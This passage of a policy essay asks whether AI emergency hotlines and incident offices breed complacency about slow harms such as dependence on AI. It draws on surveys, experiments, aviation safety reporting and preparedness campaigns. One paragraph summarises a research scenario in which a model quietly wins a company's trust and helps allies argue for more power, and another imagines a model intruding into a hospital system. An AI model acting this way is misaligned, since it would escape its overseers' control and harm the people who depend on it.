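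Administration officials opposed global rules all along in their public statements, but a critic could argue that their position might have softened without the channel. Pressure on them was growing. On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg describes a sequence that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed: small agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to check one another's compliance, and then a global alert system. Two days later Washington and Beijing agreed to something like the alert system, without the ban or the checks. They may have picked the easiest step and escaped some of the demand for the others. Showing this would require evidence that an official was ready to accept a ban before the summit and lost interest after it.

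Another part of Kratsios's speech in New Delhi gives critics better support. He named lack of trust as one of two main limits on Americans' use of AI, and said that policies to protect the public were necessary to earn that trust. A government that wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more has a motive to present any safety measure as reassuring. If the government presented the channel that way and offices adopted AI faster as a result, they could become dependent on AI sooner, even if no official had stopped working on slow harms. Kratsios was talking about domestic protections, including those for children and workers, so the speech is evidence of a motive and not of how the administration has used the channel.

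## What surveys and experiments on AI show

A government could present an AI hotline as reassuring without reassuring anyone. Researchers have shown people alarming headlines about AI, asked them how much they trust their governments, and tested campaign messages. None of these researchers told people about an AI emergency institution and then measured their concern about slow harms. Their studies still offer evidence on parts of the complacency claim, especially whether worry about one kind of AI harm rises and falls with worry about another.

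### Alarming headlines and everyday harms

Some critics of AI safety argue that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention and resources from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

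Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about AI's present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in tone.

Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

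Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, but the smaller rise was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction effect among Americans is probably small. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming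 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

### Why alarm is a poor test of reassurance

The experiments varied how frightening the news was. They did not test news that somebody is dealing with the danger, which is what people would learn from a hotline announcement. Some headlines described AI's benefits, but praising a technology is different from claiming that its dangers are under control. The published results are also about how people rate risk, while the complacency claim is about effort. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but the main article does not report their answers.

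Immediate harms are also a poor stand-in for gradual disempowerment. Hiring bias already has victims who can describe what happened to them, whereas a general loss of human influence is still mostly a forecast. In the third experiment, people rated existential disasters as less likely than immediate harms. If they think of gradual disempowerment as similarly remote, they may worry about it less than about bias, and that worry may be easier to displace. Job losses, which Hoes and Gilardi count among the immediate harms, are a partial exception because they can also build up slowly.

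In a statistical analysis of the answers, people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct clusters. This gives some reason to doubt that reassurance about AI accidents would spread to every other AI harm. But it's unclear which cluster a slow loss of human influence would belong to, or whether it would form a third.

### Do worries about AI move together?

Two worries are complements if an increase in one tends to increase the other. There is good reason to expect this with AI, because someone who learns that developers can't fully control a model has grounds to distrust it in a benefits office as well as in a weapons laboratory. Concern about immediate harms rose in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, which fits this view. So does the COVID-19 research in which people worried about the virus without worrying less about the climate.

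*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides further support from a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents answered four questions about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally, people in the United States, or future generations. The answers were consistent enough to imply an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two questions. People who worried more about one of these harms therefore tended to worry more about the others, but this doesn't prove that raising one worry in a given person would raise the rest.

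Even when worries about AI are complementary, the policies that address them may compete for governments' limited staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Companies may also use concern about catastrophe to look responsible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that companies present themselves as focused on safety and so reduce the pressure to deal with harms they already cause. This argument is closer to the complacency claim, because the public relaxes when someone appears to be handling the problem.

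Critics of hotlines have an even stronger reply, which is that if worries rise together, they could also fall together. In Hoes and Gilardi's first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of immediate harms by roughly half to two-thirds as much as ratings of existential ones. If reassurance worked the same way in reverse, a hotline that calmed people about catastrophe would also calm them about harms it doesn't address. Nobody has shown that reassurance spreads this way, but the finding that alarm spreads isn't evidence against it.

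### Trust, perceived risk and support for rules

A hotline might also change how much people trust their government. Bullock and colleagues examined how trust and perceived risk were related to support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems. After controlling for other attitudes and demographics, people who rated the risk one standard deviation higher were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing development and 0.59 standard deviations more supportive of bans.

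People who trusted government more were slightly more supportive of both policies, by 0.16 and 0.12 standard deviations. People who trusted AI systems more were less supportive, and those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing development. So if a new emergency body increased trust in government, it might also increase demand for further rules.

The simple correlations in the same survey suggest the opposite. People who trusted governments' role in AI more saw less risk (a correlation of −0.31) and were less supportive of slowing AI down (−0.28). The link between trust in governments' role and support for slowing development became slightly positive (0.08) when perceived risk and trust in companies and AI systems were held constant.

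If some people are simply trusting by nature, it makes sense to adjust for their trust in companies and AI. But if seeing the government take charge makes people think AI is less risky and its makers more trustworthy, the adjustment removes from the estimate the complacency that critics fear, and the unadjusted figure is more relevant.

If the adjusted figures of 0.49 and 0.16 measured cause and effect, a hotline that lowered perceived risk and raised trust in government by 0.2 standard deviations each would reduce support for slowing AI by about 0.10 standard deviations through lower perceived risk and increase it by about 0.03 through higher trust. Bullock and colleagues don't claim that the figures are causal. They call for experiments, which their survey can't replace, and for repeated surveys.

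Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Again, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulating it. But trust in government and trust in technology firms made no clear difference. Although Bullock and colleagues asked different questions, about slowing and banning AI rather than regulation in general, this result makes it harder to argue that trust reliably strengthens or weakens demand for rules.

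Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government control to company control, and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large. The researchers varied these features at random, so they can say that the features caused the differences in choices. But participants were choosing only between future rules. To test whether an existing body weakens demand for the next one, researchers would have to tell some participants that the body already exists.

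### Which risks would move people to act

People can worry about a harm without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

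Messages about jobs scored highest of the six themes, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest. This doesn't fit well with the idea that slow harms lack public appeal because they never produce an emergency. Losing work to AI can be a slow harm, yet people found it more compelling than extinction. Bullock and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Heinrich and Witko, in which describing AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

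The rankings are only relative, so a message can come first even if it moves hardly anyone. Picking a message on a screen is also much easier than writing to a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves want to mobilise the public. None of their themes covered the loss of human influence over governments or culture.

Focus group participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Concern about a slow harm can therefore fail to produce political pressure even if no institution has reassured anyone. A researcher who found weak support for job policies after a hotline opened would have to rule out this explanation before blaming the hotline.

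### Polls before and after the US-China channel

Americans were becoming more worried about AI before their government agreed on a channel with China on 25 September 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. California's reporting law took effect during this period and did not visibly stop the rise, but few people have probably heard of it.

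The gap between 55% and 39% shows how much wording matters. Gallup's respondents could say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, but that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Measuring an effect of the channel therefore requires comparing answers to the same question.

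Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released five days after the agreement. It found that 53% expected more harm than good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. It also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The public evidently didn't think the problem was solved. But people may have answered before they heard of the channel, and the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

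A September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC) could have captured at most a few days of reaction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Both goals concern slow harms, though some respondents probably took "human control" to mean stopping a rogue model. People also had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

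YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A channel agreed by President Trump might also affect political groups differently, reassuring some of his supporters and making some of his opponents more suspicious while leaving the overall average unchanged.

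Nobody could attribute a change in these polls to the channel, and even a real effect might be too small for them to detect. If 10% of Americans heard of the channel and a fifth of those stopped worrying about AI, national concern would fall by 2 points. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The margin for a difference between two polls of that size is about 2.5 points, so a 2-point fall would be hard to distinguish from chance.

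Interviewing the same people again would help. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans about AI in February and March and again in June and July, apparently including many of the same people. In a later round, researchers could ask who had heard of the channel and compare how their views changed with how everyone else's did. They would still have to account for how closely people follow AI news, because those who follow it also hear more of the warnings.

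### An experiment on a hotline

A direct test would assign people at random to read one of four texts of similar length.

| What people read | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| An article unrelated to AI | To record people's views without any reminder of the danger |
| An article about a possible sudden AI accident | To measure the effect of the danger alone |
| The accident article, with news that a hotline for such events now exists | To measure the effect of the hotline |
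| The same news, with a statement that the hotline does nothing about jobs or dependence on AI | To test whether honesty about its limits prevents complacency |

The most important comparison is between people who read only about the accident and people who also learned of the hotline, because both groups would have had the same fright. Comparing the hotline group with people who read about something else would show the overall effect of an announcement, since real announcements remind people of the danger while offering a remedy.

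Researchers should measure slow harms separately from accidents. They could ask participants how much they worry about offices losing the ability to work without AI, and whether they would support a law requiring offices to keep enough trained staff. Participants could also divide a small payment between themselves, a charity that works on AI accidents and one that works on job losses. Any fall in worry about slow harms would be false reassurance, because the hotline does nothing about them.

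A month later, the researchers would contact everyone again to see whether any effect lasts beyond the few minutes after reading. They would ask about slow harms before asking whether people remembered the hotline, so that people weren't reminded of it before answering about slow harms.

The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a third of the green energy default's average effect on support for a carbon tax. If 30% of participants dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,000 people in all, fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

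If the hotline reduced support for the staffing law, that would be the first direct evidence for the critics' claim that reassurance about acute harms also makes people less worried about slow ones. An increase in support would suggest that people took the hotline as a warning.

Officials would need their own version of the experiment, since they decide on budgets and know more about what such bodies do. Researchers could tell half of a group of civil servants that an incident office already exists, then ask everyone to divide a fixed number of staff between incident response, dependence on AI and unrelated work. With 300 officials in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. It would measure how officials allocate staff rather than how worried they feel.

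## How standing institutions can raise awareness of slow harms

Nobody has yet run an experiment on whether a standing AI emergency body makes people more alert, so the best evidence that it can comes from other fields. Such a body might draw attention to slow harms by keeping records that reveal a trend, by giving staff and outside groups a reason to keep raising the subject, by signalling that a government takes a danger seriously, or by applying its staff and powers to other problems.

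### Records that reveal a trend

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's, according to NASA's *ASRS*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots and controllers send it confidential reports of their own mistakes and close calls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, asked NASA to run the system because it expected people not to trust a regulator with these reports.

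By about 2002, ASRS had received 558,000 reports and issued about 4,000 alerts, fewer than one for every hundred reports. The number of reports had passed 1.3 million by 2017, according to NASA (2017). Most of these reports describe events that seem minor on their own, and their value depends on someone reading them together.

Records of close calls can reveal dangers that officials easily miss, as those from near Washington's Reagan National Airport show. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the accident investigators' analysis of what the records contained before the collision.

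| Record | What it counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport | About 18 a year |
| Radar tracks | Airplanes and helicopters within 500 feet of each other on two helicopter routes | 5.6 a month |
| Cockpit collision alarms | Instructions to a pilot to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | About 15 a month |
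| Automated proximity data | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

The rates differ so widely partly because nobody had agreed on what distance counted as too close. The last row amounts to 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024. FlightGlobal reported that figure within weeks of the crash.

Controllers in the airport's tower did see the pattern and used reports to identify hotspots, including one where the two aircraft later collided. After a near collision in that area in 2013, they proposed moving or abolishing the helicopter route, but senior managers didn't adopt the proposal. The FAA also refused to mark the hotspots on helicopter charts because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

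FAA officials with access to far more data missed the danger. An automated system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as near collisions. The reviewers mostly looked at events one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Investigators also heard that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

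The danger at the airport had built up gradually. Controllers came to rely on helicopter pilots to spot and avoid airliners, and at least one army instructor sometimes confirmed seeing an aircraft before he had found it. Each safe landing made the habit seem more reasonable. An office can come to depend on an AI system in much the same way. The airport case shows that reports of small events can expose a slow drift years before it causes a disaster, although managers there didn't act until the disaster happened.

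Something similar happened with the Boeing 757, whose wake can overturn a smaller aircraft flying behind it. In a report the FAA published as an appendix, investigators counted five accidents and incidents after December 1992, in which 13 people died. They also collected confidential ASRS reports of wake encounters. The FAA then increased the distances between aircraft, according to the NTSB. The ASRS reports helped define the problem once the deaths had drawn attention to it.

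Airlines have the same difficulty learning from events that seem harmless. Peter Madsen, who studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007 with Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, told The Daily Universe that near misses people consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks" (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that the study found airlines learned from a near miss if it fell into a recognised category and that category had already caused accidents. A slow AI harm would probably meet neither condition, since few incident forms have a category for it and it may never have caused an accident.

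An AI office could still learn about slow harms from reports of sudden ones. For every outage, it could ask on the incident form whether staff had been able to do the work without the AI system. If 20% of reporting offices answered no one year and 50% did three years later, the AI office would have evidence of growing dependence that no single report contained. It would need to check that the same kinds of offices were reporting in both years, because voluntary reports are not a representative sample. It would also get no reports from offices that never had an outage, or whose outages fell outside the legal definition of an incident.

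### Staff and allies

Policies can create their own supporters. A new programme gives some people money, jobs or a reason to organise, and those people then influence what the government does next. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* made the idea prominent.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces this process through Social Security, the American state pension. Older Americans were once less active in politics than the middle-aged, but became one of the most active groups as their pensions grew. Rising education and better health could explain part of the change. But they explain less well why poorer pensioners, who depended most on Social Security, were especially likely to contact officials about it, even though richer people are usually more active in politics.

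ASRS gained allies more deliberately. An advisory committee of people from across aviation helped design the system, and its members promoted it to their unions and associations. NASA credits them with much of the system's acceptance among pilots. NASA has an interest in praising its own programme, but the system has survived since 1976, through many changes of government.

An AI incident office would struggle more to win such support because it wouldn't send people monthly payments. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also lacked a large constituency. It advised legislators on new technologies from the 1970s and its reports were widely respected, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and few voters had any reason to notice.

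The office's allies may also want it to keep doing what already benefits them. Cybersecurity firms would probably lobby for more incident response but would have little reason to ask for work on the loss of junior accounting jobs. To build support for work on slow harms, a government could give seats on the office's advisory committee to professional bodies, trade unions and local councils, whose members would notice such harms early. This suggestion is an inference from ASRS, and nobody has tried it with an AI emergency body.

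Contact with an agency can discourage people too. The political scientist Joe Soss interviewed Americans on welfare in the 1990s and found that those who saw their caseworkers as unresponsive tended to conclude that government in general wouldn't listen to them. People who report AI problems and never hear back may draw the same conclusion. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sends a monthly bulletin based on the reports it receives to more than 80,000 pilots, controllers and others, partly to show people that their reports are used.

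### What a government's warning tells people

A new emergency body may lead people to think a danger is serious enough to need one. Sweden has some of the best evidence on how people respond when a government tells them to prepare. In 2018 its civil contingencies agency, MSB, sent a brochure called *If Crisis or War Comes* to 4.8 million households. In a follow-up survey, 63% of respondents said it had made them think more about how they would cope in a crisis (MSB, 2019).

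Researchers questioned the same group of Swedes just before a national preparedness campaign and again two weeks after it. Afterwards, people assigned more responsibility for preparedness to various actors, including ordinary citizens. If the campaign had made them complacent, we would expect them to have left the matter to the authorities. The short interval makes other explanations for the change less likely, although there was no comparison group of Swedes who hadn't seen the campaign.

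Later reactions included more fear. In January 2024, Swedish leaders warned at a security conference that war could come to the country. MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) reported that 38% of people surveyed afterwards felt more worried and a third had begun to think more about supplies at home. The agency then sent out a new brochure and surveyed just over 2,000 people in early 2025. Its *Undersökning visar* (2025) reports that the brochure was popular and that people knew more about the country's preparedness, but that many felt worried when it arrived.

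The agency that wrote the brochures commissioned these surveys, which mostly record what people said about their own reactions. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also came between the two brochures, so it could explain much of the later worry. Engagement with preparedness also varies with social background, political involvement and trust in the authorities, according to research from Örebro University.

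An AI hotline would send a much weaker signal than the Swedish brochures, which were delivered to people's homes. Like Protect and Survive in Britain, the brochures were meant to get people to prepare, whereas a line between two governments requires no action from the public. The brochures also dealt with sudden crises. Their example suggests that people pay more attention to a danger when their government describes it to them, so there is little reason to expect a message about rogue models to make anyone think about dependence on AI unless it mentions that too.

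Preparing for the next storm may also leave people less ready for future ones, according to *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, which followed residents of Florida and Texas for five years. People who protected their households against storms felt less at risk, which was reasonable. But few bought flood insurance or made their homes more storm-proof, and on average people didn't expect the danger to grow. The comparison with AI is loose, because people assemble their own first aid kits but don't set up their own hotlines.

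### Moving people and powers to other problems

Emergency staff have sometimes ended up working on slow harms. In 1951, during the Korean War, American public health officials set up the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a corps of doctors ready to investigate disease outbreaks. Fear of a biological attack helped them win support for it. In the early 1970s one of its officers, Philip Landrigan, investigated lead pollution around a smelter in El Paso, Texas. About half the young children living within a mile had high levels of lead in their blood, although most showed no obvious symptoms. Landrigan and colleagues later linked such levels to lower scores on intelligence tests.

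Defenders of AI emergency bodies could hope for this sort of change. The service already had trained investigators, relations with local health departments and a reputation that helped it gain access. But it also belonged to an agency whose job covered disease in general, and a blood test could detect the harm before anyone looked ill. An AI incident office with a narrow legal mandate would lack these last two advantages. For instance, a power to demand documents after an accident may not let officials ask a company how many trainees it has stopped hiring.

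Smaller changes of subject are easier. When the FAA or Congress has a question, ASRS staff can search their reports and send a summary within a week or two. They have done this for subjects as different as passenger misconduct and pilots entering runways by mistake. Sweden began an annual preparedness week in 2017 for serious accidents and peacetime crises. According to MCF's *Budskapsplattform Beredskapsveckan 2026*, the organisers changed its name in 2023 to reflect a wider range of dangers, including war. War is also an acute danger, so this example shows only that a campaign can widen its scope without starting again.

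Staff can also shift away from slow harms. After 2001, American planners turned from floods to terrorism, using many of the same skills. An AI office that could take up slow harms in a quiet year could drop them just as quickly after an attack.

### How a narrow escape can reassure people

The main evidence against all this concerns near misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but did not because of luck. An incident office will collect many of them, and publishing them could make people less careful.

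Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers tend to count near misses as successes and therefore learn little from them. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, extended the idea to households facing storms, finding that people who had information about an earlier near miss saw less danger and took fewer precautions. The effect appeared in professional risk experts as well as the general public, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

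How a near miss is described can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind resilient near misses and the second kind vulnerable near misses. She thinks near misses change how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is.

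An AI incident office could describe the same hypothetical event in two accurate ways. It could report that a model gained access to a hospital's booking system, that staff removed it within two hours, and that no patient was harmed. Or it could add that an engineer noticed the intrusion only because she had stayed late, and that nobody would otherwise have checked until Monday. An office that wants credit for its work has a reason to publish the shorter account.

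In *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023) tested how a real near miss affected people's estimates of flood risk. Late in 2018, a storm caused floods across much of northern Italy, but the Seveso, a river that often floods parts of Milan, did not overflow. The researchers gave 241 people in and around the city a text about the river's history of flooding. Some also read that it had not overflowed in the storm and saw a picture of the dry riverbed. These people rated the risk of future floods at 3.92 on a seven-point scale, against 4.47 for the others. The effect was not clearly weaker among people living in areas that flood, where the ratings were 3.77 and 4.44 respectively.

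It is less certain that the text changed what anyone did. People who had read about the near miss were about as willing to protect their homes as the others. The researchers found only an indirect effect, in which people who saw less risk expected less damage and so were less inclined to prepare. It may also be reasonable to lower one's estimate of flood risk a little after a river gets through a severe storm without flooding. Bogani and colleagues then simulated a neighbourhood in which near misses raised expected flood losses by about 5.5%, but that figure is based on differences in interest in insurance that weren't statistically significant.

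Real close calls don't always make people careless either. Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of people in South Carolina, where residents evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

Near-miss research mainly supports the view that AI incident reports could make people complacent about accidents. Slow harms produce few near misses. For example, there is seldom a day when a country almost loses its ability to work without AI. None of the near-miss experiments tested whether narrowly escaping one danger makes people less worried about a different one.

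### The case for preparedness

Advocates of AI crisis preparedness don't usually present it as a substitute for preventing harm. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) write that it "could complement existing efforts", such as safety standards and tests of dangerous capabilities. They argue that a government should prepare for plausible threats even when experts disagree about how likely they are, as it does for terrorism and pandemics. A country with no plan will have to improvise if prevention fails.

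Some of the paper's proposals would operate even when there is no emergency. A government agency would regularly interview employees of leading AI companies, auditors would work inside those companies, and an emergency unit would forecast what future models could do. People doing these jobs could notice gradual changes that a hotline would miss. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model slowly wins the trust of a company's staff by producing useful scientific ideas, and helps its allies argue for more power. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact.

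Wasil and colleagues define preparedness in terms of time-sensitive threats to national security. Their scenarios cover loss of control, model theft and biological weapons. If an interviewer trained to look for those dangers heard that nobody on a team could check the model's work any more, they might record it only if it seemed relevant to one of those dangers.

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (2025), Tegan Maharaj, an AI researcher with a background in ecology, connects emergencies to slow harm more directly. She says that AI disasters now look unavoidable, and that some people almost hope for one because it might make the public understand the risks. She doubts it would, having seen how the world responded to climate disasters. Her proposals include AI-free zones, a wider range of people in positions of power, and human backups for work that AI systems do.

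Maharaj argues that off switches won't work in practice without these measures, because turning off a system that everyone depends on would be too disruptive. If she is right, a government that is serious about emergencies has to deal with dependence on AI beforehand, and it could start with drills. Suppose a benefits office normally handles 1,000 claims a day with AI, and manages 400 on a day without it. If it manages only 250 in the same drill two years later, officials have a dated measurement of a slow harm that they can put in a report, though nobody has shown that they would act on it. The drill would be worthwhile for emergency planning alone, so the office wouldn't need to persuade anyone that gradual disempowerment is likely.

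### Designing a body that doesn't oversell itself

A standing institution could publish a plain statement of what it does not cover. This idea rests on one experiment with borderline results, in which people kept supporting a carbon tax when researchers told them how little a green energy default would achieve. Nobody has tested such a statement for an emergency body. The Washington collision shows what can happen without one. Three army pilots told investigators they had assumed that the altitudes on the helicopter chart kept them clear of airliners, but the route was never designed to do that, and the chart carried no warning. The people who most need such a statement may be professionals who use a system every day, so it should appear on the form or screen they use as well as in a press release.

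Aviation offers some support for publishing regular reports in years without an alert, since ASRS's monthly bulletin reminds pilots about safety whether or not there has been a crash. But a report whose main message is that nothing happened could reassure people, as thousands of uneventful tanker voyages did in Alaska. Sending more alerts isn't a good solution, because people may start to ignore them. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are a nuisance, and that so many nuisance alerts can dull their response to important ones. It would probably be better to publish the results of drills and the share of offices that can still work by hand, and to follow Tinsley and colleagues in saying plainly how a near miss could have turned out worse. The effect of such reports on worry about slow AI harms is untested.

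A separate budget for slow harms, which managers couldn't spend on incidents, is also untested. It would stop incident reviews with legal deadlines from using up the time and money meant for work on dependence. But it could also limit funding if a finance ministry took the fund's existence as proof that slow harms already had enough money.

The evidence for outside review is better but mixed. The FAA's own reviewers missed the risk over the Potomac, while independent investigators found it in the FAA's data within weeks, though they already knew where the crash had happened. They proposed a public database of close encounters, objectively defined, so that outsiders could look for patterns before the next accident. In the chemical industry, outside auditors did not affect how fast Responsible Care members cut their emissions. Reviewers of an AI body would probably need access to its raw reports,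 freedom to publish, and permission to ask about harms outside the incident definition.

An expiry date would force legislators to decide every few years whether to keep the body. Nobody has tested whether this limits false reassurance. Policy feedback suggests that a body with strong allies would be renewed as a formality, while one without them might close during a quiet spell, just when its records were becoming long enough to show a trend. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring someone to preserve the records and continue the drills if the body closed. A duty to review the body, without an expiry date, may be too easy to ignore. FAA rules required officials to review helicopter route charts every year, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done so around Washington, and the route stayed on the chart until after the crash.
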